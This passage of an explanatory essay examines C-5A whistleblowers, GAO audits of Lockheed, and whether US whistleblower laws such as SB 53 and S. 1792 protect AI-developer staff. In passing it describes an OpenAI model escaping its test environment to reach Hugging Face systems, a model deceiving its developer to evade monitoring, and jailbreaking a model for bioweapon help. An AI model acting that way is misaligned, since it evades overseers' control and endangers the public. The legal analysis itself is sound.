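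|---|---|
| Higher ceiling price for abnormal economic conditions | $143 |
| Higher ceiling price for provisional items and change orders without firm prices | $114 |
| Higher ceiling price for interim repricing of run B | $300 |
| Payment limit raised from 90 to 95 percent of the ceiling price, April 1970 | $73 |
| Payment limit raised from 95 to 100 percent, September 1970 | $75 |
| Total | $705 |

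After being told that it had paid Lockheed too much, the Air Force raised the limits on progress payments by $705 million. Because this was an increase in the limits, and some of it reflected real inflation and work that Lockheed had done under change orders, it can't be added to the $400 million to give an overpayment of $1.1 billion. The run B item, though, came from the repricing formula, so it grew out of Lockheed's own overruns.

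When the Air Force converted the contract to cost reimbursement in May 1971, the negotiators took all the earlier payments into account. In November 1971, the Defense Department announced plans to revise the form contractors used to request progress payments. The revised form, which omitted Lockheed's method, took effect on 1 April 1972.

GAO attributed the reform to the audit agency's report and later studies by the Defense Secretary's office, although Durham had testified only eight weeks before the November announcement. Durham was right about the overpayment, but the Pentagon's auditors had documented it 19 months before he appeared in front of Proxmire.

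The finding also does not show that Lockheed got the $400 million by recording missing parts as installed. Under this formula, the amount depended on what Lockheed had spent, so a false completion record would not have raised it. A false record might have helped the company in other ways, for instance by making the Air Force less likely to suspend payments over delays. Durham's charges about money and about parts were both sound, but each needs its own evidence.

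### The charges of 1972

Durham kept making accusations after the staff study, but they held up less well. In September 1972 Representative Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat, sent the GAO two letters about new charges, which Durham had supported with ten stores requisitions (slips workers use to draw material from the stockroom) and other documents.

Durham made four allegations. He said workers broke Air Force and Lockheed rules by requisitioning replacements for damaged material instead of filing a discrepancy report, a form that records what went wrong. He said Lockheed was concealing millions of dollars' worth of scrapped material this way. He also said it had installed parts on C-5 and C-130 aircraft without heat-treating them, and that it created extra scrap by issuing larger pieces of material than the job required.

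The GAO replied to Aspin in March 1973 that the material on all ten requisitions was worth $578. Eight of the requisitions, worth $292 together, were for replacements. One of the other two was for a tool used on the L-1011 airliner, and the other was for strengthening a purchased C-5 part. More than half of the $578 had gone to the L-1011, which had nothing to do with the Air Force.

GAO found no rule violations. The Air Force had no specific instructions on how a contractor should issue material, and Lockheed's own procedures allowed workers to use requisitions for replacements. Lockheed estimated that processing a discrepancy report cost about $94, while the replacement material averaged less than $37 per requisition, so the reports Durham wanted would usually have cost more than the material. Nine of the ten requisitions identified the original job and carried the proper approval, and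 the tenth did not need a job number.

The finding on oversized pieces was similar. Lockheed's procedures told the stockroom to issue the size nearest to what the job needed and to take back any leftover piece at least two feet long, so a worker could receive more metal than the order specified without anyone wasting it.

The heat-treatment charge was the most serious of the four, because it concerned safety. Controlled heating and cooling gives a metal part the hardness its design requires, and an untreated part can look identical to a treated one. Lockheed tested the hardness of every part that required treatment and checked again just before the part entered the stockroom. GAO staff watched the testing and spoke to the employees who did it, and GAO concluded that these checks gave assurance that untreated parts did not reach the aircraft.

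Aspin had asked GAO to use a statistical sample to find what share of similar requisitions were irregular. GAO declined, reasoning that Durham's ten were consistent with normal practice. That was a sensible way to save auditors' time, but ten requisitions worth $578 neither support nor refute Durham's claim that millions of dollars of scrap went unreported.

The finding on heat treatment has a similar limit. The GAO examined the inspection system but did not report testing parts from finished aircraft. Durham had earlier complained that Lockheed's aircraft did not always match its procedures, and the GAO's staff had accepted his evidence of missing parts, so a good inspection procedure was not enough to show that parts had been properly treated. But Durham had made a specific and alarming allegation, and nothing the GAO found supported it. The burden was on him to produce stronger evidence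 than ten small requisitions.

### What partial substantiation means

How much of Durham's case the auditors confirmed depends on how one counts. In the staff study, the GAO upheld the charges about progress payments, missing parts and Chattanooga in full or in substance. It found a smaller fastener overrun than Durham had claimed, accepted part of the charge about kits and postponed the question of duplicate purchases. A year later it rejected his charge of broken rules and found no support for the rest of his new allegations. Measured in dollars, the progress payments outweigh everything else, and the government needed Durham less on that charge than on any other.

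An allegation of waste usually contains several claims that are best judged separately: that something happened, that it cost a certain amount, that it broke a rule and that someone intended it. Durham was most reliable on what had happened in the factory, which he knew directly. He was less reliable on cost, which he had to estimate from incomplete information, and least reliable on rules, because he mistook practices that looked improper to him for violations. Lockheed's method of billing for progress payments was lawful, though the GAO thought it wrong, and the requisitions broke no rule.

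None of this makes Durham dishonest. Someone on a factory floor sees part of an operation and has to infer the rest, which an auditor can examine. But his mistakes do affect what the law should protect. A law that covered only reports accurate in every detail would have left Durham unprotected for what he said about the fasteners, even though the overrun was real and nobody from the Air Force had looked into it.

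Professional investigators also often confirm only part of a complaint from inside a plant. In May 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general, DoD OIG, received a hotline complaint about C-5 work under Lockheed Martin, the company's successor, and sent investigators to Marietta. They substantiated four of its six allegations, all concerning the government's own conduct: it had failed to discourage the repeated delivery of components that did not meet requirements, had accepted defects that it then paid extra to correct, had given Lockheed Martin work that only officials should do, and had not followed its own process for corrective action. Durham's complaint, more than forty years earlier, had also revealed lax supervision by the government.

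### The defect in the wing

The charges of Durham's that the GAO checked did not include the C-5A's most dangerous fault, its thinned and cracking wings. Proxmire held hearings on the wing repair program in August and September 1980, then asked the GAO to review how the Air Force had handled the problem.

According to GAO's *C5A Wing Modification* (1982), engineering data from 1967 gave the Air Force its first warning that Lockheed's wing designs might limit what the plane could do in service. The Air Force's technical advisers recommended looking into whether Lockheed could run the structural tests earlier. Lockheed replied that it could not, because of the production schedule. This concurrency was expensive because Lockheed kept building wings before it had run the tests that could have exposed the fault.

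After the wing broke in a ground test in 1969, inspectors also found fatigue cracks in one of the flight-test aircraft. These cracks grow as a structure bends under repeated loads, so a wing that is strong enough on its first flight may still wear out far too soon. The Air Force had asked for a plane that would last 30,000 flight hours, but it eventually set the safe limit for the original wings at 7,100.

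The timing of the 1971 settlement left the government responsible for the wing defect. The restructuring, which began in May, released Lockheed from its duty to correct at its own expense any faults in aircraft it had already delivered. The Air Force had accepted 40 planes by September, when it first had enough test data to recognize that the wings might need major repair or replacement. Durham testified that month.

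GAO concluded that the Air Force had few alternatives to accepting deficient planes, because the military needed them and Lockheed was close to failing. It did not accuse the Air Force of concealing the fault, but it found that the Air Force had depended on Lockheed for the test results. Air Force officials said the tests had been good but had come too late. GAO saw no need for the government to build its own testing capability, as long as the Air Force enforced its newer rule requiring at least one full lifetime of fatigue testing before a decision to produce an aircraft.

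The thin wings made repairs necessary, but part of the $1.5 billion bill was avoidable. In early 1973 the Air Force planned only to rework some wing components. Later that year it decided to replace the center and inner wing boxes, the main load-bearing structures, because Lockheed estimated this would be cheaper. It added the outer boxes after finding that refueling in flight was damaging them. In 1977 the RAND Corporation suggested that a shorter service life of 15,000 to 20,000 hours might keep the planes flying until the end of the century. GAO criticized the Air Force for keeping its target of another 30,000 hours and not considering cheaper repairs at that point, when only a small part of the work was complete. By 1982 GAO thought it was too late for alternatives.

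Lockheed did not have to compete for the contract to replace the wings. GAO considered this justified, since no other company wanted the work and only Lockheed had the facilities and expertise for it. Lockheed would not guarantee how long the modified planes would last, and it gave only limited warranties. If a defect appeared, the government would still pay the full cost of correcting it, and Lockheed would lose part of its fee.

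Neither man appears to have raised the wing defect. In 1968 Fitzgerald told Congress of unexpected technical difficulties, but the U.S. Supreme Court's account of his testimony does not mention the wings. None of Durham's charges that the GAO examined concerned the thickness of the wings. Durham checked planes against records, which would probably not have revealed the defect, because a thinned wing panel built to an approved drawing would have matched. The engineers who had the design data and the Air Force advisers who asked for earlier tests were best placed to see the danger.

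## General whistleblower law since the C-5, and whether it covers AI developers

Fitzgerald could contest his dismissal because he was a veteran in a federal post. Durham was employed at will, the default in the US, which meant that Lockheed could dismiss him for any reason that no law forbade. By 1970 federal law forbade dismissals for union activity and for characteristics such as race, sex and age, but it did not stop Lockheed from getting rid of a manager who complained about missing parts. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which Nixon signed in December 1970, protected workers who reported hazards in their own workplace. The act would have done little for Durham because his complaints were about the aircraft.

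A few state courts had begun to make exceptions. In 1959 a California court let a union official sue over his dismissal, which he said was for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. Most states now have some version of this "public policy" exception. Georgia, where Durham worked, still does not, so state law would offer him little more today than it did then.

In his 1971 testimony, Durham suggested protecting people who report such matters. Congress has since done so one industry or subject at a time. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a survey by a legal research institute, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Railroad workers and food workers each have their own law, and employees of airliner manufacturers got one in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. An engineer at an AI developer has to find an existing law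 that covers what she wants to report.

### How a retaliation claim works

Most of these laws require a worker to prove roughly the same things, starting with the fact that she made a disclosure the law protects. Usually she needs only a reasonable belief that the facts fell within the law's subject, so an honest mistake does not defeat her claim. Durham would have needed that allowance for his estimate of the fastener overrun. However, a worker can lose her case by reporting to the wrong recipient. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had reported concerns about financial controls to a Seattle newspaper, because the law they relied on did not cover reports to the press.

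She must also show that the employer knew or suspected that she had made the report when it penalized her. This is easy for someone who complained to her own manager, as Durham did, and harder for someone who reported anonymously. Dismissal, demotion and many lesser penalties count as retaliation. A worker who resigns, as Durham did, must either base her claim on what the employer did to her before she left or show that the employer made the job intolerable.

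The whistleblower must also connect her report to the penalty. Congress adopted a generous test for federal employees in 1989 and later copied it into several other laws. Under this test, the report need only have been a contributing factor, even if there were other reasons. If the official knew of the report and acted soon afterward, that may be enough to prove the connection.

The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which has to show that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Under the 1989 test, it must show this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one, under which the more probable account wins. The worker does not have to prove that the employer wanted revenge. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2024 in the case of Trevor Murray, whom the bank UBS had dismissed after he reported pressure to slant his research.

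These rules might well have changed the result of Fitzgerald's case at the Civil Service Commission, which found too little evidence of retaliation. Under the contributing-factor test, he could have relied on timing, since he lost his tenure and Lang listed ways to remove him soon after he testified. The Air Force would then have had to prove that it would have removed him even if he had not testified. It could have argued that his superiors already disliked him for his cost reports, but a modern tribunal might treat those reports as protected disclosures too.

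A worker who wins a retaliation case can generally get her job back, along with lost pay and legal costs, and some laws double the lost pay. Winning does not require anyone to fix the danger she reported.

### Laws for federal employees

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 abolished the Commission that had heard Fitzgerald's case. It prohibited federal managers from punishing employees for disclosing lawbreaking, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific ..." It also set up an Office of Special Counsel to investigate complaints, but employees had few ways to pursue a case that the Special Counsel declined. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 let employees take their own cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal staff, and introduced the contributing-factor test.

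For a time, even the 1989 Act might not have protected Fitzgerald. Federal courts came to deny protection to employees who disclosed something already known, or who made a disclosure as part of their normal duties. Fitzgerald, whose job was to find excess costs, had confirmed a figure that Proxmire already had. Congress overrode both sets of rulings in 2012.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the Act's danger standard would suit AI safety warnings but covers only government employees. An engineer at a private AI developer who notices a serious hazard in a model therefore cannot use the Act, even though a federal scientist who finds the same hazard in testing months later can.

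### Laws tied to government money

Several other laws can protect the staff of private companies.

| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Usual time limit for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act, as amended in 1986 | False claims for federal money | No fixed list; includes the employer, the government or a court | 3 years |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 (defense contractors) | Waste, gross mismanagement or lawbreaking on a Defense Department contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, GAO, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement, a court, or company staff responsible for dealing with misconduct | 3 years |
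| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds, breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | 6 years |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a supervisor or a colleague able to investigate | 3 years |

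The False Claims Act, passed in 1863 when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. It was of little use to Durham in 1971 because Lockheed's billing method was lawful and a 1943 amendment had barred suits based on information the government already had, such as the overpayment. In 1986 Congress relaxed that restriction, raised the private person's share to between 15 and 30 percent, and prohibited retaliation against employees who help expose a false claim.

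An AI developer that sells to the government can break this law like any other supplier. If it bills the Pentagon for a safety test it never ran and fires an engineer for trying to stop the bill, she has a claim. She may need stronger evidence than under the 1989 test, because several courts require proof that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. The Act does not help an engineer worried about a chatbot sold to the public unless the company has also made a false claim for federal money.

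Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code comes closest to Durham's situation. Congress passed the first version in 1986, fifteen years after he testified, and in 2013 extended it to cover complaints made inside the company. Today it would probably protect his complaints at Lockheed and his testimony to the Proxmire subcommittee. An employee must first take the claim to the Defense Department's inspector general, and can sue in federal court if the department denies relief or takes too long. Burden shifting also applies to the claim.

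This law could matter a great deal to AI staff. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on deals that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for up to $200 million. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal in August 2026. Section 4701 protects reports of a serious danger even when no one has broken a law. Its wording on danger does not mention the contract, but a court might still expect the danger to have some connection to it.

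It is unclear whether section 4701 covers the prototype deals, though. The section refers to contracts and grants, whereas the Pentagon announced OpenAI's deal as an "other transaction," a flexible type of agreement outside most procurement rules. *Subpart 203.9*, the procurement rule that implements the section, does not protect contractors' employees whose disclosures concern the activities of an intelligence agency. An engineer who finds a fault while adapting a model for the National Security Agency may therefore have to rely on other protections.

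The company also has to be a contractor. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The department was by then preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models before the end of October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's engineers could thus lose this protection because of their employer's dispute with the Pentagon over safety limits, while engineers at Google who report the same kind of danger keep it. A parallel law, section 4712 of title 41, covers contractors of civilian agencies and might protect Anthropic's engineers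 if the company has such work.

### Fitzgerald's influence on the statutes

*Ernie Fitzgerald*, a short profile by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, calls Fitzgerald instrumental in the passage of the 1978 Act and says his disclosures led to the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act. It gives no evidence for either claim.

Fitzgerald's case seems to have helped persuade Congress to protect whistleblowers in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, but it did not produce the Act on its own. In its report on the bill, a Senate committee argued for protecting "the Pentagon employee who discloses billions of dollars in cost overruns," a description that fits Fitzgerald closely. But the committee also wanted to protect other kinds of disclosure, including warnings about nuclear plants, and whistleblower protection was only a small part of the Act. President Jimmy Carter mainly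 wanted to make the civil service easier to manage, and Watergate had drawn attention to political interference in federal jobs.

The claim about 1986 is weaker, at least for the C-5. Eighteen years had passed since Fitzgerald's testimony, and Congress was reacting to newer scandals about overpriced spare parts and poorly performing weapons. The same scandals led to the first protection for contractors' employees. Fitzgerald may well have influenced both laws, but through his later work on spare parts.

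His case has no evident connection to the two financial statutes. Sayidali and colleagues trace Sarbanes-Oxley to the collapse of the energy company Enron and Dodd-Frank to the 2008 financial crisis.

### Laws that protect investors

Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to publicly traded companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that it may protect employees of public companies with AI products if they report shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been listed for years, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. OpenAI was still privately held in early December.

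Whether Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee can depend on when her company listed its shares. An Anthropic engineer who told her manager in December 2026 that the company had misled investors about a model's safety tests could have a claim under the Act if the company then punished her. The Act probably would not have covered the same conversation in July 2026.

Dodd-Frank can also protect staff at private companies, because these companies sell shares to investors and can defraud them. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its protection against retaliation covers only people who report to the SEC, so an engineer who first takes her concern to her manager, as Durham did, is not covered until she also reports to the SEC. The law offers double back pay for retaliation and, in large cases, a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and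 Arnold, 2025) puts the total paid in rewards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, to more than 444 people.

The SEC can also act before anyone suffers retaliation. Its Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement. One case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

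Both laws offer only limited protection to someone worried about public safety. A model that could help a terrorist becomes a securities matter only if the company has misled investors about it or broken an SEC rule, even though most of the people it could harm own no shares. An engineer might be able to present her safety concern as one about disclosure to investors, but her protection would then depend on what the company had told them.

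### California's Labor Code

Most companies that train frontier models have their headquarters in California, and LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. It covers reports of violations of any federal, state or local law, whether the employee makes them to the government or inside the company. It also prohibits employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports.

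The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company cannot defeat a safety engineer's claim simply by showing that it paid the engineer to look for faults. In 2023 the California Supreme Court also held that a report can qualify when the person receiving it already knows about the violation.

California also shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Wallen Lawson, a sales representative for the paint maker PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in unwanted colors so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported the practice and later lost his job. In 2022 the California Supreme Court held that Lawson had to show only that his report contributed to his dismissal. PPG would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

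When a legislature gives AI developers a new duty, as California did with SB 53 in 2025, section 1102.5 also covers employees who report a breach of that duty. It does not cover reports of a dangerous decision that breaks no rule.

### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that her employer has sent the Pentagon fabricated test results to get paid. She tells the head of compliance and loses her job. Section 1102.5 covers her because she reported a breach of the law. She could also sue under the False Claims Act, and perhaps under section 4701.

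She might instead work for a private developer with no federal contracts. In an example from LawAI, internal tests show that a model can give highly effective help to someone making a biological weapon, after a little "jailbreaking" to get around its safeguards. The company releases it anyway, and an employee warns the government. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect her. The other laws in the table do not protect her either, because the company has not cheated the government or misled investors. If fired, she could argue that the dismissal violated public policy, but could not know beforehand whether a court would agree. SB 53 now protects some warnings of this kind, though it sets a high threshold.

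Bullock and Arnold describe a case in between. A company learns that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to circumvent, and misrepresents the test results in public. They doubt that an employee who reported this in confidence would have any legal recourse. Their view seems slightly too pessimistic for California, since false public statements about a product may break consumer protection law, and section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to suspect a violation. But the employee would need a lawyer to know this, and she might still lose.

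The requirement that the reported conduct be illegal also limits the evidence an engineer can safely hand over. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer could still sue an engineer who used confidential test data to report a danger that broke no law.

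Some legislatures have dropped the requirement that an employee report a violation of law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI shows that Illinois also protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" in good faith. Federal employees have had similar protection since 1978, so courts have long interpreted the phrase. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be. A warning that a model already gives working instructions for an attack fits this test better than a warning that some later model may escape human control. Bullock and Arnold expect that a federal AI bill with the same wording would probably not cover fears of highly speculative harm.

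The difference matters because an engineer could have correctly warned that the C-5A's thinned wing would crack without being able to name a law that anyone had broken. Section 4701 might protect that engineer today, because it covers dangers as well as violations. An AI engineer with an equally sound warning would have the same protection only if her employer had the right kind of government contract or she worked in one of the few states that protect such reports.

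## Laws written for staff of AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly closed the gap in protection for staff who report dangers that break no law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of the Act requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it also adds a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code. Some bills in Congress would go further than California's law, and others would override it. The European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to AI in August 2026, and New York has relied on an existing law.

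### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is almost certainly longer now. Anthropic had already described itself as a company the bill would govern when it wrote to legislators in support.

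The chapter protects a "covered employee," meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), causing death, injury or property loss
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt
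- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk

An engineer who tests models for their usefulness to bioweapon makers is clearly covered, but coverage outside the safety team is less clear. LawAI points out that anyone in information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a court that reads the law broadly might include a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the people who work on catastrophic risk. An employee has to decide whether to report a concern before any court has ruled on which reading is right.

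### The danger she must believe in

A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

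She needs only reasonable cause to believe all this, so she would still be protected if she overestimated the risk on good grounds, but not if her honest estimate fell below the Act's threshold. LawAI observes that, on the Act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths isn't serious enough to report to the government. New York's law has no such threshold and can cover serious harm to one person.

The single-incident rule excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months. The human-oversight requirement excludes a cyberattack of any scale that a person directs with a model's help. The Act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada. This exclusion matters more now that several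 developers work for the Pentagon, although an engineer on such a project may have protection as a defense contractor's employee.

### How the bill shrank

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which compared the versions. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, replaced that list with the narrow definition. The newspaper reported that this excluded thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and temporary workers.

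*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal of contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections among the changes made "to address opposition concerns." Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee noted that the chapter would not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

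The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the entire chapter. They argued that existing law already covered AI staff who reported illegal conduct. They also argued that companies need a clear line because researchers can reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. They wrongly told the committee that Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety. Their objection to vagueness is stronger, but the amended bill did little to address it. An engineer now has to judge whether a danger is substantial and estimate how many people it might kill.

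Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors took the developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. The trade-secret argument would be stronger if the Act protected people who went to the press. It protects covered employees only when they report to officials or inside the company, and their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a contractor reporting to the Attorney General would expose few secrets.

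The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said soon after it passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had taken part in them. He defended the result as the first law he knew of to protect reports of a safety practice that might be legal. The newspaper pointed out that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads had protected such reports for years, including those from contractors. Wiener had proposed wider protection in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

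Under the text of the law, a covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which is by definition something that may still happen. The newspaper therefore went too far in reporting that staff generally have no protection until harm has occurred. It based this on the fact that three of the four critical safety incidents require actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. When a reporter asked Wiener whether the law protected warnings before or after the harm, he said he thought it was both.

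### What everyone else can report

SB 53 helps ordinary staff mainly through the duties it places on their employers, because any employee can report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5. The Act expressly preserves this right for staff outside the covered group.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. LawAI considers this the first protection for staff who correct what a company has said about its safety framework.

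In the earlier example, a developer misrepresented its tests of a model capable of devastating cyberattacks. An employee who reports this no longer needs to find a consumer protection law that the false statements broke. If they concern catastrophic risk, she can cite SB 53 itself, even if she works in marketing. Her position resembles Durham's on the factory floor, where the records listed parts that the aircraft did not have. The wing engineer's position is harder, because if the company has followed its framework and described the danger accurately, only a covered employee can use the new chapter to report a danger that remains.

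Under SB 53, a covered employee may take her concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means the state's or the federal one, but this probably makes little difference, since the federal Attorney General is surely a federal authority. Neither Luskin nor LawAI is sure that "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. This doubt matters more, because a covered employee who testified to Congress as Durham did could not be certain that the law protected her.

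### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

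With such a channel, managers at a company like Lockheed could not keep a complaint like Durham's from the board. But an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI describes how an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry can therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under the chapter if the company punishes her. The Act does not forbid a company to try to find out who made a report, and in a small safety team the subject of the report may be enough to identify the person.

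### Proof and remedies

The burden of proof shifts as it does under section 1102.5. The employee can also ask the court for an injunction during the case. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would make her colleagues afraid to speak up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Fitzgerald waited years for a ruling, so an order that could keep someone in her job during the dispute is a considerable improvement.

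The chapter provides for legal fees but, as Luskin complains, does not mention back pay or damages. LawAI reads it as bringing in the Labor Code's existing remedies. That seems right, because the Act's remedies are in addition to those in other state laws. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaches its own safety framework. The cost and embarrassment of a lawsuit would deter a company with at least $500 million in revenue more than the retaliation penalty would.

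It is less clear what happens to the danger an employee reports. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks the Act but, according to LawAI, has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. SB 53 gives nobody powers like those the GAO used to check Durham's charges. The law's first public results are due from January 2027, when the Attorney General must begin reporting each year, in anonymized form, on the disclosures received from covered employees.

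### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. The sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, and the bill has a companion in the House. LawAI traces the Senate bill partly to the controversy over exit agreements that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign.

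The U.S. Senate text protects reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a failure or lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" means roughly as good as the state of the art at the time, so a lapse that exposed only an obsolete model would not count.

An "AI violation" can be a breach of any federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Under this second meaning, which is central to the bill, an employee need not name a law that the company has broken or predict how many people might die. Read strictly, though, the violation is the failure to respond appropriately, not the danger itself, so a company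 might argue that an engineer who went straight to the government had not given it time to respond. That argument should fail in most cases because the bill protects employees who reasonably believe that a violation has occurred.

A 2026 example from Sayidali and colleagues shows how much the wording matters. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency. To be protected under SB 53, she would have needed to be a covered employee with reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a high threshold for a single intrusion. Under S. 1792, she would have needed to believe only that the company was mishandling a substantial and specific danger.

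The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any business that pays them, not just AI developers, so it could protect a hospital worker who reports a dangerous diagnostic system. Workers may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. This list would have covered both Durham's complaints to his managers and his testimony. The list does not include journalists.

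Under S. 1792, a worker would first complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. The bill takes its procedure and burden of proof from the whistleblower law for airline workers, which also requires a complaint within 90 days. The bill's much longer time limits, up to six years and in no case more than ten, apply to the court action. A worker who relied on those limits and missed the 90-day deadline might never get to court.

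A worker who won would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into arbitration first. SB 53 does not prohibit forced arbitration.

### Gaps in the bill

AIWI (2026), an organization that supports whistleblowers at frontier developers, wants Congress to pass the bill but proposes amendments. Its director co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, which identifies several weaknesses.

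S. 1792 would stop a company from enforcing a silencing agreement against a whistleblower but would not punish it for imposing one. An employee who doesn't know that the agreement is unenforceable may still stay silent. SB 53 is stronger here, at least for covered employees, because it forbids a developer from making a contract that prevents a protected disclosure.

The bill also leaves out people the company doesn't pay, such as academics and volunteers who test its models. The company can still retaliate against them by closing their accounts or suing them.

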